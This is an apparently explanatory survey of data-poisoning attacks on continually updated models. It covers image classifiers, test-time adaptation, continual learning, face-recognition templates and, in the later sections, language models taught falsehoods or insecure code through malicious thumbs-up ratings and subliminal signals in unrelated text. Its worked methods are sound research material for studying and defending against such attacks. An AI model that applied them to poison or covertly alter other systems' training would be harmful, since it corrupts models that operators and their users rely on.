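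The alternative is to differentiate through the entire training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for large models. Each update takes the previous weights as its input, so the chain rule applies to the whole run. The method trains the model, then works backwards. It computes how G depends on the final weights, multiplies by the derivative of the last update to get how G depends on the weights one step earlier, and repeats this back to the start of training. At each step it adds the direct effect of the poisoned inputs on that update. In the one-weight model, each backward step multiplies the derivative by 0.82.

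The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, which is too much to store. Engstrom and colleagues' program saves a few states and recreates the others by retraining from the nearest saved one. For a run of 1,000 steps, it could keep around 30 saved states instead of 1,000, but it would have to do the training about four times over. They used this method to compute exact gradients for models with billions of parameters.

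The method was tested as an attack on a small image classifier trained on 40,000 pictures in ten classes. Poisoning 1,000 of those pictures, or 2.5%, lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean test pictures from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions.

That figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve, because Engstrom and colleagues had first altered the training procedure. Differentiating through ordinary training isn't useful, because a tiny change in the data can lead to a very different model thousands of steps later, and the gradients often come out as infinite. They moved some layers around and scaled down the model's output to make the procedure smoother. A real attacker can't control how the victim trains. When the researchers put the same poisoned pictures into an ordinary training run, accuracy fell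 from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is still a large drop from poisoning 2.5% of the data.

Stolen weights would have been of little use in this attack. Each trial trained a new model from random starting weights on a freshly shuffled dataset, so the poison didn't depend on any particular set of weights. The attacker needed the other 39,000 training pictures and the details of the training procedure, but a thief with a copy of a deployed model will usually have neither.

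### Planning a series of inputs

An attacker who sends many inputs to a continually updated model can do better by planning them together than by choosing each one separately. An input that has little effect by itself may change the weights in a way that makes the next one much more effective. Engineers use optimal control theory for this kind of problem, such as steering vehicles and running chemical plants. Here, the attacker steers the model's weights, using the poisoned inputs as controls.

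How well the attacker can plan depends on what they know about the rest of the data. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) makes the assumption most favorable to the attacker, that they know the entire stream, including its order, before it starts and can alter a limited number of inputs. The attacker can then compute the effect of each alteration on every later set of weights by the same backward multiplication.

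Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish attackers who care only about the model at the end of the stream from those who care about its behaviour throughout. They tested attacks for both goals on simple classifiers learning from streams of 400 examples, with data that included handwritten digits and spam. Except on one artificial dataset, attacks that exploited the order of the stream clearly beat both flipping labels and a standard attack that ignored order.

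Where in the stream the attacks altered inputs depended on the learning rate and the attacker's goal. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, attackers who cared about the final model altered inputs near the end. This fits the one-weight model, where honest data gradually dilutes early poison. Attackers who cared about the whole run mostly altered inputs near the beginning, so that they benefited for longer. A good strategy for them was to use part of the budget on the first few inputs and spread the rest evenly to keep the model from recovering. When the learning rate fell quickly, early inputs were the best targets for both goals because later ones hardly moved the weights.

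Real attackers don't know what other users will send tomorrow. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore consider one who knows only the data that has arrived so far. At each step the honest input is zₜ, and the attacker replaces it with aₜ. The total cost to the attacker is

Σ γᵗ [ λ G(θₜ) + price(zₜ, aₜ) ], with θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, aₜ)

The penalty grows with the size of the alteration, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the goal relative to that penalty. γ, a number slightly below 1, makes steps further in the future count for less.

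The attacker uses the data seen so far to generate a plausible continuation of the stream, simulates the model's next hundred or so updates on it, and searches for the series of alterations with the lowest total cost. The attacker then makes only the first alteration, observes the result, and plans again from the new weights. Engineers call this model predictive control. It tolerates bad forecasts fairly well because the attacker replans after every step.

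The clearest test used a learner that tracks the centres of two clusters of numbers. The data clustered around −1 and +1, the learner's estimates began at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to drive them out to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the costs were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Planning, future unknown | 1265 |
| Planning, future known | 1256 |

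Planning ahead helped a great deal here, even without knowledge of the future, which added almost nothing. The planners made large alterations early on to move the centres near the target quickly, and then needed only small ones to keep them there.

The greedy attacker failed because the model learned slowly. Consider a learner that estimates an average by the rule θₜ₊₁ = 0.99θₜ + 0.01aₜ. Moving an input by 1 moves the estimate by only 0.01 at the next step, but this effect fades by just 1% per step, so its total over all later steps is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1. The greedy attacker counts only the next step's effect, a hundredth of the total benefit, against the full penalty for altering the input, so it finds almost no alteration worth making.

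The pattern held on ten tests with real data, such as measurements of tumours and banknotes. Greedy attacks were barely better than no attack. Planning matched an attacker who knew the future on all seven tests where it looked 80 steps ahead. On the other three, the researchers planned only 20 steps ahead to save time, and the attack fell short of that standard. Computing time limits the method. The researchers allowed up to 24 hours on an ordinary desktop processor for 300 poisoned inputs, and the models had a few dozen features at most. The same calculation would be much harder for a model with billions of weights.

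Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on what the attacker loses by having to guess the distribution of the data. If the guess is off by ε, the extra cost is at most

γ C ε / (1 − γ)²

where C is the largest possible cost of a single step. This is less reassuring for the attacker than it looks. With the γ of 0.99 that they used, the bound is 9,900 Cε, but the total cost can never exceed 100 C in any case. So the bound has something to add only if ε is below about 0.01, which would be a remarkably good guess. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that ignorance of the future does the attacker little harm.

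Not knowing the past inputs is a more serious problem for a thief. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper knows the starting weights, the update rule and every input so far, and can calculate the live model's current weights exactly by replaying the updates. A thief can't do that without seeing other users' inputs. The thief also has to add their own inputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker can intercept and rewrite everyone else's.

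Researchers have mostly not taken this approach beyond small models. Bose and colleagues describe the attacker's problem in the same terms, but they use that description to prove upper limits on the damage, and only for very simple learners. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, still lists attacks on incrementally updated models as future work.

### How far can steady tampering push a model?

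If an attacker tampers indefinitely, clean data keeps pulling the model back, and the two effects eventually balance. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) calculates where they balance for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

Their attacker alters labels and leaves the inputs alone. If the correct label is y and the attacker would like the model to answer y\*, the model receives

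(1 − a) y + a y\*

With a at 0 the label is honest, and with a at 1 it is exactly what the attacker wants. Suppose first that the data comes in very large batches and that a stays constant. The model ends up fitting the labels it receives, so it settles a fraction a of the way from the correct answers to the attacker's. The attacker wants to get as close as possible to their own answers, but tampering has a cost, C, which might stand for effort or for the risk of getting caught. In suitable units, they minimise

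½ (1 − a)² + ½ C a²

Setting the derivative to zero gives −(1 − a) + Ca = 0, and therefore

a = 1 / (C + 1)

This is also how far the model shifts. If tampering carries no penalty (C = 0), the model shifts all the way to the attacker's answers. It shifts halfway at C = 1 and a fifth of the way at C = 4.

A smooth shift in the weights can cause an abrupt collapse in accuracy. Suppose the model sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output, and the attacker wants every answer reversed. When the model has shifted by 0.4, an output that should be +1 becomes +0.2, which still gives the right class. At a shift of 0.6 the output is −0.2, which gives the wrong one. Every input changes class at the same point, so accuracy stays at 100% until the shift reaches 0.5 and then drops to zero. The drop happens at C = 1, with accuracy perfect above that value and zero below it. (The formula printed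 in the paper reverses this, but the derivation is clear.) An operator who watched only accuracy would have no warning, although the model's outputs would have been shrinking towards zero for some time.

With smaller batches, chance variation in the data turns the sudden drop into a steep slope. Margiotta and colleagues found the same shape when they attacked several image classifiers that distinguished the digit 1 from 7 or cats from dogs. They trained only the last layer of the larger classifiers.

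Small batches also help the attacker. For a greedy attacker who applies the same a to every label in a batch of P examples, the average shift is

1 / ( C · P/(P + 2) + 1 )

At C = 1, this gives 0.75 for batches of one, 0.55 for batches of ten, and 0.5 for very large batches. The bigger shift also takes less tampering. By the same analysis, the average a is 0.25 for batches of one, about 0.45 for batches of ten, and 0.5 for very large batches.

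The reason is easiest to see with a single input feature, x. A false label moves the weight in proportion to x², so it has a large effect when x is far from zero and almost none when x is close to zero. An attacker who handles one example at a time can tamper heavily with the influential examples and leave the others nearly alone. The greedy rule does this by making the amount of tampering, a, proportional to x². If x follows a bell curve centred on zero, this has three times the effect of spreading the same amount of tampering evenly, which is why an average a of 0.25 produces a shift of 0.75. In a batch of ten, the attacker has to pick one value of a for all the examples, influential or not, and loses most of the advantage.

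So the batch size matters only because of that restriction. If the attacker can choose a separate a for each label, the shift at C = 1 returns to 0.75 for any batch size, so increasing the batch size would not help the operator.

Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker did almost as well as one who knew the future. This seems to contradict what Zhang and colleagues found, but the two greedy attackers weigh the next step differently. Margiotta and colleagues multiply the benefit at the next step by a large number to account for the lasting effect on the model. In the linear model, a good choice is the number of features divided by the learning rate, which was 50 in their simulations. Because their attacker looks only one step ahead, it avoids nearly all of the computation that planning requires. It still needs the model's current weights at every step, because the right amount of tampering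 depends on how far the model still has to move.

All these results assume that the attacker can tamper with every label, whereas a thief who acts as an ordinary user supplies only a small share of the data. Margiotta and colleagues covered this case too. If the attacker controls a fraction ρ of each large batch, the shift becomes approximately

1 / (C/ρ + 1)

With 1% of the labels, the penalty on tampering is in effect a hundred times as large, and at C = 1 the model moves only about 1% of the way to the attacker's target. This attacker doesn't know how much clean data there is, and an attacker who did could tamper harder to compensate. But when large batches dilute uniform tampering, the shift is ρ times a, so reversing the model's answers with 1% of the labels would require a to be above 50, with labels far outside the normal range. Where the label is yes or no, a can't go above 1, so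 uniform tampering can't shift the model by more than the attacker's share of the data.

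## What damage have such inputs done to image classifiers and other small models?

Researchers have used poisoned inputs to make image classifiers misread other people's pictures, collapse after a single update, forget old classes and fail to learn new ones. They have also used such inputs to get an impostor past a face-recognition system.

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has 100. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so classifiers for them take little computing power to train. The attacker often controls a tenth of the incoming data, and in several tests all of it, whereas one user of a popular service would supply a tiny fraction. The results are therefore better evidence that a kind of damage is possible than of how much damage a thief could do to a large commercial model.

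### Errors on other people's pictures

Test-time adaptation gives an attacker an unusually direct way to reach other users, because the model handles their inputs together. Tent and similar methods recompute the averages in their normalisation layers from each incoming batch. For a signal z inside the network, such a layer computes

(z − μ) / σ

where μ is the signal's mean over the batch and σ is its standard deviation. Anyone who gets a picture into the batch changes μ and σ for every other picture in it.

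Suppose 19 clean pictures produce signals with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds a picture with a signal of 20. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. For a clean picture with a signal of 0.5, the layer's output drops from 0.5 to about −0.11, so its sign flips even though the attacker didn't change that picture.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an attack on six adaptation methods. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the other pictures in the batch. The attacker picks a victim's picture and a wrong label, then adjusts the pixels of their own pictures until the model, after recomputing its averages, gives the victim's picture that label. Five of the six methods also take a gradient step, but the attack mostly ignores it, so the attacker doesn't need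 to know which method the operator uses.

The batches contained 200 pictures. CIFAR-10-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. ImageNet-C, the harder test, consists of corrupted versions of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ranges cover the six methods.

| Pictures | Attacker's share of the batch | Victim's picture got the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 93–99% |
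| ImageNet-C | 10% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 46–55% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83–93% |

The attack worked better on the larger photographs, so it isn't safe to assume that tests on tiny pictures always exaggerate the danger. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to attack. On CIFAR-10-C, under the same conditions, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against a network with 16 of these layers and 93% of the time against one with 28.

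The same method can cause general damage. By controlling 10% of each batch, the attacker raised the error rate on ImageNet-C pictures it had not tampered with from 47.8% to 79.0% for a model that only recomputes its averages, and from 45.5% to 75.0% for Tent. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can add a term to the attack's objective that preserves accuracy on every picture except the target. On CIFAR-10-C, with control of a fifth of the batch, this limited the accuracy loss on other pictures to about two percentage points, and the attack on the target still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

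The poisoned pictures don't have to look strange either. When Wu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to about 3% of the brightness range, which is almost invisible, the attacker needed 32 poisoned pictures in the batch of 200 to succeed nearly every time on ImageNet-C. They also hid the changes in artificial snow within a batch of snowy photographs. With 20 poisoned pictures, this attack succeeded in 64–68% of trials.

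Most of this harm ends with the batch. A model that only recomputes its averages does so again for the next batch, so the attacker has to add malicious inputs each time. The attack is somewhere between evasion and poisoning, since it causes errors on other people's clean inputs but has little lasting effect on the model. A thief would also have trouble carrying it out, because the stolen copy supplies the weights but not the other users' pictures. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider might see those pictures. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) also argues that it is overly optimistic to assume access to real-time weights when the model keeps updating.

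*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with much less information. This attacker never sees the deployed model's weights or answers and doesn't know its architecture. The attacker does know which adaptation method the model uses, and has pictures similar to the ones the model learned from. The attacker trains a surrogate model on those pictures and uses it to prepare the poison.

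One of the four methods they attacked, test-time training, gives the model a side task that needs no labels. The program rotates each incoming picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the model to identify the rotation. The side task shares most of its layers with the main one, so this training usually helps the model handle unfamiliar pictures. The attacker adds noise that makes the surrogate misjudge the rotation, and training on such a picture changes the deployed model's shared layers in a way that harms the main task. The target was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. After 100 poisoned pictures in a row, its accuracy on heavily blurred photographs had fallen by 37 percentage points, to 27%.

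Another method, called DUA, keeps running averages for the normalisation layers and blends in each new picture:

new average = (1 − m) × old average + m × the picture's average

The blending rate m starts at about 0.1 and falls towards 0.005. Cong and colleagues poisoned this model by adding random noise to pictures, which requires no surrogate or stolen copy. In the paper's most dramatic result, ten noisy pictures lowered a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. Ten were enough because m is high at the start, so with these settings the first ten pictures supply more than half of the running averages.

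Tent was more resistant. After the researchers fed it 40 batches of 200 poisoned pictures, which they had prepared on a surrogate with a different architecture, its accuracy fell by 12.5 points on foggy pictures and 15.2 on pictures with altered contrast.

In all those tests, the poisoned pictures arrived without interruption. Mixing them with ordinary pictures weakened the attack considerably. When a random half of the stream was poisoned, test-time training still classified 88.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 93.4% without an attack. When one picture in five was poisoned, Tent's accuracy fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the kind of picture.

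The models also recovered. Cong and colleagues sent poisoned pictures to the DUA model, followed by 500 clean ones, and then measured its accuracy on blurred photographs. Accuracy was 66.6% when they had sent 50 poisoned pictures and 66.2% when they had sent 500. The amount of poison hardly mattered because of the blending formula. Each clean picture replaces at least 0.5% of the running averages, so 500 of them leave at most 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, of the poisoned values. When they sent the 500 clean pictures first and the 500 poisoned ones second, accuracy ended at 44.4%.

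A long run of clean inputs offered little protection. With test-time training, 5,000 clean pictures raised accuracy on blurred photographs by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned ones then lowered it by 22.6. Cong and colleagues think models will inevitably recover from their attacks, and they leave the study of attacks that cause irreversible damage to future work. They add that a temporary drop in accuracy is enough to cause a safety incident, which is plausible for a system such as a car that reads road signs.

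### A collapse prepared in advance

An operator who monitors accuracy can halt training when it starts to slide. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that gives such an operator no time to react. The attacker alters a long series of batches so that the model keeps most of its accuracy but becomes fragile. A single training step on one more batch, the trigger batch, then does the damage. (This has nothing to do with the trigger of a backdoor.)

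As the earlier two-weight example showed, models that give the same answers can respond differently to the same update, and one can be far more fragile than the other. A model with weights of 2 and 3 and a model with weights of 0.1 and 60 both multiply their input by 6. Suppose each takes one training step on an input of 1 whose correct answer is 7, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The first model's output moves from 6 to about 6.26, slightly closer to the correct answer. The second model's output jumps to about 78, even though the training example was correctly labeled.

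Pang and colleagues look for weights at which learning from the trigger batch makes the model worse at everything else. They do this by lowering the product

∇L(ordinary data) · ∇L(trigger batch)

where L is the loss. The product is normally positive, because learning to classify one batch of photographs also helps with others. If it is negative, a small training step on the trigger batch raises the loss on ordinary data. During the preparation, the attacker chooses pixel changes whose training gradient points in two directions as far as possible at once. One is the gradient of the honest batch, which preserves accuracy, and the other is the direction that lowers the product. Both depend on the current weights, and the attacker recomputes them at every step.

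Pang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 that learned CIFAR-10 by ordinary gradient descent in batches of 100. The attacker could alter every picture in each batch by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The preparation lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.2%, a drop that an operator might put down to chance. One training step on the altered trigger batch then lowered it to 70.1%. Without the preparation, a trigger batch altered by the same amount lowered accuracy only from 83.4% to 80.5%. When the attacker altered only 10% of each batch, the last step lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 75.1%.

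The paper opens with a much bigger drop, from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step. That figure comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker spent 1,000 steps altering the gradients directly. A thief who can only submit inputs can't do that, so the drops of 6 to 12 points are the relevant ones. Even those assume that the attacker sees the live weights at every step, which a copy doesn't provide.

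Spreading the poisoning over many updates also lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to any one picture, as noted in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a follow-up paper on detecting these attacks.

### Making a model forget

Many models that learn one task after another limit forgetting with a penalty of the kind that Hu and Duan studied:

loss on the new task + λ × penalty for moving weights that matter to old tasks

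The setting λ controls how strongly a penalty keeps the model from changing. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) alters the data for a new task so that a model protected by such a penalty forgets the old tasks anyway. The attacker has the new task's data and the model's weights from just before it trains on that data, but has none of the old data and doesn't know which penalty the operator uses.

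The attacker first reconstructs stand-ins for the old pictures from the weights, a technique called model inversion. The attacker starts from arbitrary pictures and adjusts the pixels until the model confidently assigns each one to an old class, while keeping the pictures fairly smooth and making the signals inside the network match the averages stored in its normalisation layers. In one test, using these stand-ins led to 28.8 points of forgetting, about as much as using the real old pictures.

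The attacker then adds noise to the new task's pictures. They simulate one training step on the copy, measure the resulting loss on the reconstructed pictures, and adjust the noise to raise that loss. Jian and Yang used the same one-step shortcut for bilevel optimisation. A "reckless" attacker tries only to make the model forget earlier tasks, while a "cautious" one also tries to keep it accurate on the new task in case the operator tests it.

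In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-100 as ten tasks of ten classes each, and the attacker added noise to every picture in the tenth task. The noise could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the earlier tasks, on average, under five versions of the penalty.

| Penalty method | Clean data | Random noise | Cautious attacker | Reckless attacker |
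|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.2 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 |
| AFEC | 2.9 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| ANCL | 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 30.4 |
| MAS | 1.8 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| RWALK | 6.0 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 21.6 |

The random noise column shows that noise at the 30% limit does a good deal of damage without any calculation. With RWALK, it did more than the reckless attacker's noise. The comparison is cleaner at a limit of 10%, where forgetting with EWC was 5.1 points with random noise, about the same as with clean data, and 12.6 points with the reckless attacker's noise. The attacker's calculation accounts for the difference, though the effect is much smaller than at 30%.

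With EWC and the stronger noise, the cautious attacker still cut accuracy on the new task from 68.3% to 42.2%, a drop that any operator who tested that task would notice. Raising λ reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the model worse overall.

The attack weakened somewhat as the model accumulated more tasks. When Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, the attack caused 17.5 points of forgetting at the tenth task and 14.0 at the twentieth, compared with about 2 or less on clean data. It also caused less forgetting when they altered only part of the latest task, though they report that it remained effective when they altered a small share.

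*BrainWash* matches a thief's situation more closely than most of these experiments do. The attacker needs one copy of the model, from just before a training round, and uses it both to simulate the update and to recover data that the operator has thrown away. But the thief would also need to know the next task's data and be able to alter at least part of it.

### Choosing what the model rehearses

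Other continually learning models avoid forgetting by keeping a small store of old examples and mixing some of them into each new batch, a method called replay. An attacker can exploit replay without altering any data.

In Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, the attacker is an insider who controls which stored examples the model replays. The attacker can't see the weights or change any picture or label. The operator checks that the number of replayed examples stays fixed and that the mix of classes stays close to normal. Within those limits, the attacker chooses the mix p that will

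maximise Σ u_c p_c, subject to D(p, p₀) ≤ δ

Here p_c is the share of replayed examples that come from class c, and p₀ is the normal mix. D measures the distance between the two mixes, and δ is the largest distance that the operator's check allows. u_c estimates how much harm replaying more of class c does, based on the recent losses that the training system logs.

One version of the attack measures distance by total variation, the total share moved from some classes to others. If ten classes normally have 10% each, a δ of 0.1 lets the attacker give one class's whole share to another, so that the model stops rehearsing it. A second version uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the best mix has the form

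p_c ∝ p₀,c × e^(α u_c)

with α as large as the limit allows. This shrinks many classes a little and removes none entirely, which makes it harder to spot.

Sharshar and colleagues tested both versions on a ResNet-18 with a store of 500 examples. With the simplest kind of replay on CIFAR-10, the Kullback–Leibler version reduced final accuracy from 50.4% to 29.3%, and the total-variation version reduced it to 25.1%. The Kullback–Leibler version also cut accuracy by more than 40% of its original value on three harder image datasets. Also on CIFAR-10, *BrainWash*, which alters the images themselves, left accuracy at 25.5%, although it was designed for models that use penalties rather than replay.

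These results don't fit well with the explanation that the attack works by changing the mix of classes. The model replayed 50 examples at a time, so moving one to another class would use a fifth of the total-variation allowance. But in 95% of the batches in the first test, that version used no more than about a twentieth of the allowance, so the class mix can hardly have changed in those batches. The harm may have come from the choice of examples within each class, which the operator's check doesn't measure. But when the researchers favoured high-loss examples without limiting the class mix, the model they tried it on became slightly more accurate. The experiment probably shows that whoever controls replay can do serious harm, but it doesn't show why.

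This attack doesn't use stolen weights, and an outsider can't choose what the model replays. But an outsider's poisoned inputs might still end up in the store, and the model would then learn from them repeatedly.

### Blocking what comes next

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) attacked models' ability to learn new things. They ran 4,480 simulations on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. The models learned ten classes one at a time, using three continual-learning methods, iCaRL, DER and ER-ACE.

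Some of their attackers alter the pictures of the class that the model is about to learn. They copy the model, train the copy on the new class, and use it to compute slight changes to the pictures. On average they altered fewer than half of the class's 5,000 pictures, in ways a person would struggle to see. The model then scored close to zero on clean pictures of that class, while DER normally scored above 80%. An operator would find out as soon as they tested the new class, but by then the model would have gone through the failed update.

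A more ambitious attacker poisons one class to block the next, leaving the blocked class's own data clean. Kluss and Bunzel's attempts to do this using the weights mostly failed. One version lowered accuracy on the next class by up to 10% but raised it in some runs. The other had no effect on DER and mixed effects on the rest. Accuracy on the poisoned class fell by as much as 70%, which would have revealed the attack. The attacker has to forecast two rounds of training, and the copy may not predict the model well enough that far ahead.

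Plain mislabelling worked better. The attacker labels every picture of one class as a class the model will meet later, such as handwritten 2s as 9s. When the real 9s arrive, the model has already learned to associate that label with 2s. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 40% on CIFAR-10 and up to 62% on MNIST. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, but has to know which class is coming and control every label in a round of training. Anyone who glanced at the labels would also notice the mislabelling.

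### Getting past a face-recognition system

Poisoning can also give an attacker access to a device. Many face-recognition systems use a neural network to turn a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. They store a few of these lists as the device owner's template and compare each new face with it. Because people grow beards and get older, some systems adapt by adding new samples to the template after a successful login, while the network's weights stay fixed.

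*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed how an impostor can move in small steps to exploit a face recognition system that stores the faces it accepts. Suppose that the system accepts any face within a distance of 1 from a stored one, and that the impostor's face is 3.5 away from the owner's. The impostor first alters their appearance to present a face 0.9 away from the owner's, which the system accepts and stores. A face at 1.8 is now close enough to be accepted, and after that a face at 2.7. The impostor's own face is then only 0.8 from the nearest sample, so they can log in without a disguise. The owner's original samples are still stored, and the owner notices nothing.

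In Lovisotto and colleagues' study, the attacker has to stand in front of the camera and can't feed it digital images. The attacker has one photograph of the owner and doesn't know the stored template. When the attacker knew the network and the rule for updating templates, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to plant a sample. It succeeded in about 15% when the attacker didn't know the network and had to prepare the disguises on surrogate models.

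That is a large and lasting advantage for the attacker who knows the network. This network doesn't learn after release, so a stolen copy would stay exact for as long as the product used that version. Only the template changes, and the attacker didn't need to see it.

The damage is also easier to undo than a change to the weights, because the owner can delete the template and enrol again. But the owner would need a reason to do that, and the attack hardly changes the system's error rates. Lovisotto and colleagues' own detector instead checks for a series of updates that all move the template the same way, and it caught more than 99% of the attacks after two planted samples.

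## Can a language model be taught bad habits this way?

The attackers in the image experiments could usually give a classifier pictures to learn from. People who use a language model can rarely supply its training examples this directly, because the model writes most of the answers it later learns from. They can still influence it by rating those answers or by getting their own text into its training data. Researchers have tested malicious ratings directly, and that attack requires no knowledge of the model's weights. A stolen copy might matter more to an attacker who can get text into the training data, but the evidence for that is indirect.

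### Rating the model's own answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only write prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. A model seldom produces the falsehood the attacker wants to reward, so the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and clicks thumbs up whenever it gives the false one. When the operator trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to favour the false statement, even when nobody has asked it to choose at random.

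Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p, and that this answer earns a reward of 1 and the true one earns 0. Under the kind of gradient formula that Cursor uses, the average push towards the false answer is proportional to

p(1 − p)

for each prompt the attacker sends. That comes to 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, because the attacker almost never gets anything to reward. The push also vanishes as p approaches 1, when the model has nothing left to learn. A random choice between two answers is therefore close to ideal for the attacker. In tests of the prompts alone, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time. The two smaller models in the study produced it 47% and 68% of the time.

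The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues built a simulated log of 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They trained the model on the log, then tested it by having it choose between two answers and by asking it open questions.

| What the attacker taught | Chose the bad answer of two | Gave it in reply to an open question |
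|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who relied on such a test would have seen nothing wrong.

The false facts barely spread to open questions, the kind people normally ask a chatbot. Even 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000 had no effect on these questions. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the model repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. The insecure code spread much more easily, probably because the model could already write it and only had to be trained to produce it more often. This code skipped a check on whether a website is genuine, an omission a programmer could easily overlook.

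In the two-answer test on financial news, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when those hundred were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings. Margiotta and colleagues found that an attacker with 1% of the labels could move a model only about 1% of the way, but in their setup the honest labels answered the same questions as the false ones and pulled the model back. Ordinary feedback about recipes or homework does little to correct a falsehood about the stock market. Millions of honest ratings therefore protect an operator well on popular subjects but perhaps hardly at all on obscure ones.

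These results came from a training method called KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. They describe the effect as comparable, but their figures for DPO look much weaker, at 11% in the two-answer test and 5% on open questions.

These experiments used small open models and simulated users. Hillel and colleagues say that AI companies periodically train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did for its ChatGPT update of April 2025, but they could not test the companies' safeguards. A stolen copy would add little to this attack, because anyone can estimate p by sending the live model the same prompt several times. The copy would let the attacker try out a training round first and check whether what the model learned carries over to open questions. That might avoid wasting many ratings, though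 Hillel and colleagues didn't test it.

### A hidden signal in unrelated text

An attacker who can get text into the training data could write out the falsehoods they want the model to learn, but the operator might notice them. Subliminal learning might let the attacker use text that looks harmless to any reader.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. They gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything from the lists that might refer to the trait, then trained a second model, the student, on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than it had before the training.

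Other groups have since reproduced the effect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used 30,000 lists of whole numbers below 1,000 for each animal. When the teacher was instructed to love an animal, their 8-billion-parameter Llama student named that animal almost every time.

A model with one adjustable weight, w, and two outputs shows how this can happen. One output, 2w, stands for the trait, and the other, 3w, stands for something unrelated, such as the next number in a list. Teacher and student both start with w at 1. Training on the trait raises the teacher's weight to 1.5, which also moves its unrelated output from 3 to 4.5. The student then trains only on the teacher's unrelated output. Its own output is 3 and the target is 4.5, so with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, one training step raises its weight to 1.09. The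 student's trait output rises from 2 to 2.18, although nothing in its training data concerned the trait.

The same thing happens if the unrelated output is −3w in both models. The teacher's output is then −4.5 and the student's is −3, and the student's weight again moves to 1.09. The minus sign cancels out because it enters the calculation twice, once when the teacher's weight changes the teacher's output and once when the student's error changes the student's weight.

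The cancellation doesn't happen if the models differ. Suppose the teacher's unrelated output is 3w and the student's is −3w. The student outputs −3 when the target is 4.5, so training lowers its weight from 1 to 0.55 and its trait output drops to 1.10. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers has moved the student away from the teacher's trait.

The general version follows the same lines. Let h be the unrelated output, and let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the weights that both models started from. If d is small, the student's training step is proportional to (∇h · d) ∇h. How far this step carries the student in the teacher's direction is then proportional to

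(∇h · d)²

which can't be negative because it is a square. If the teacher got its trait from one small step of gradient descent, a small step by the student also can't raise the loss that the teacher was trained to lower, apart from errors in the approximation.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result for a network's predictions. Its example is an image network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs that are not used for this. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise alone, yet it recognises digits much better than chance. As in the one-weight model, the teacher's training changes layers that both sets of outputs share.

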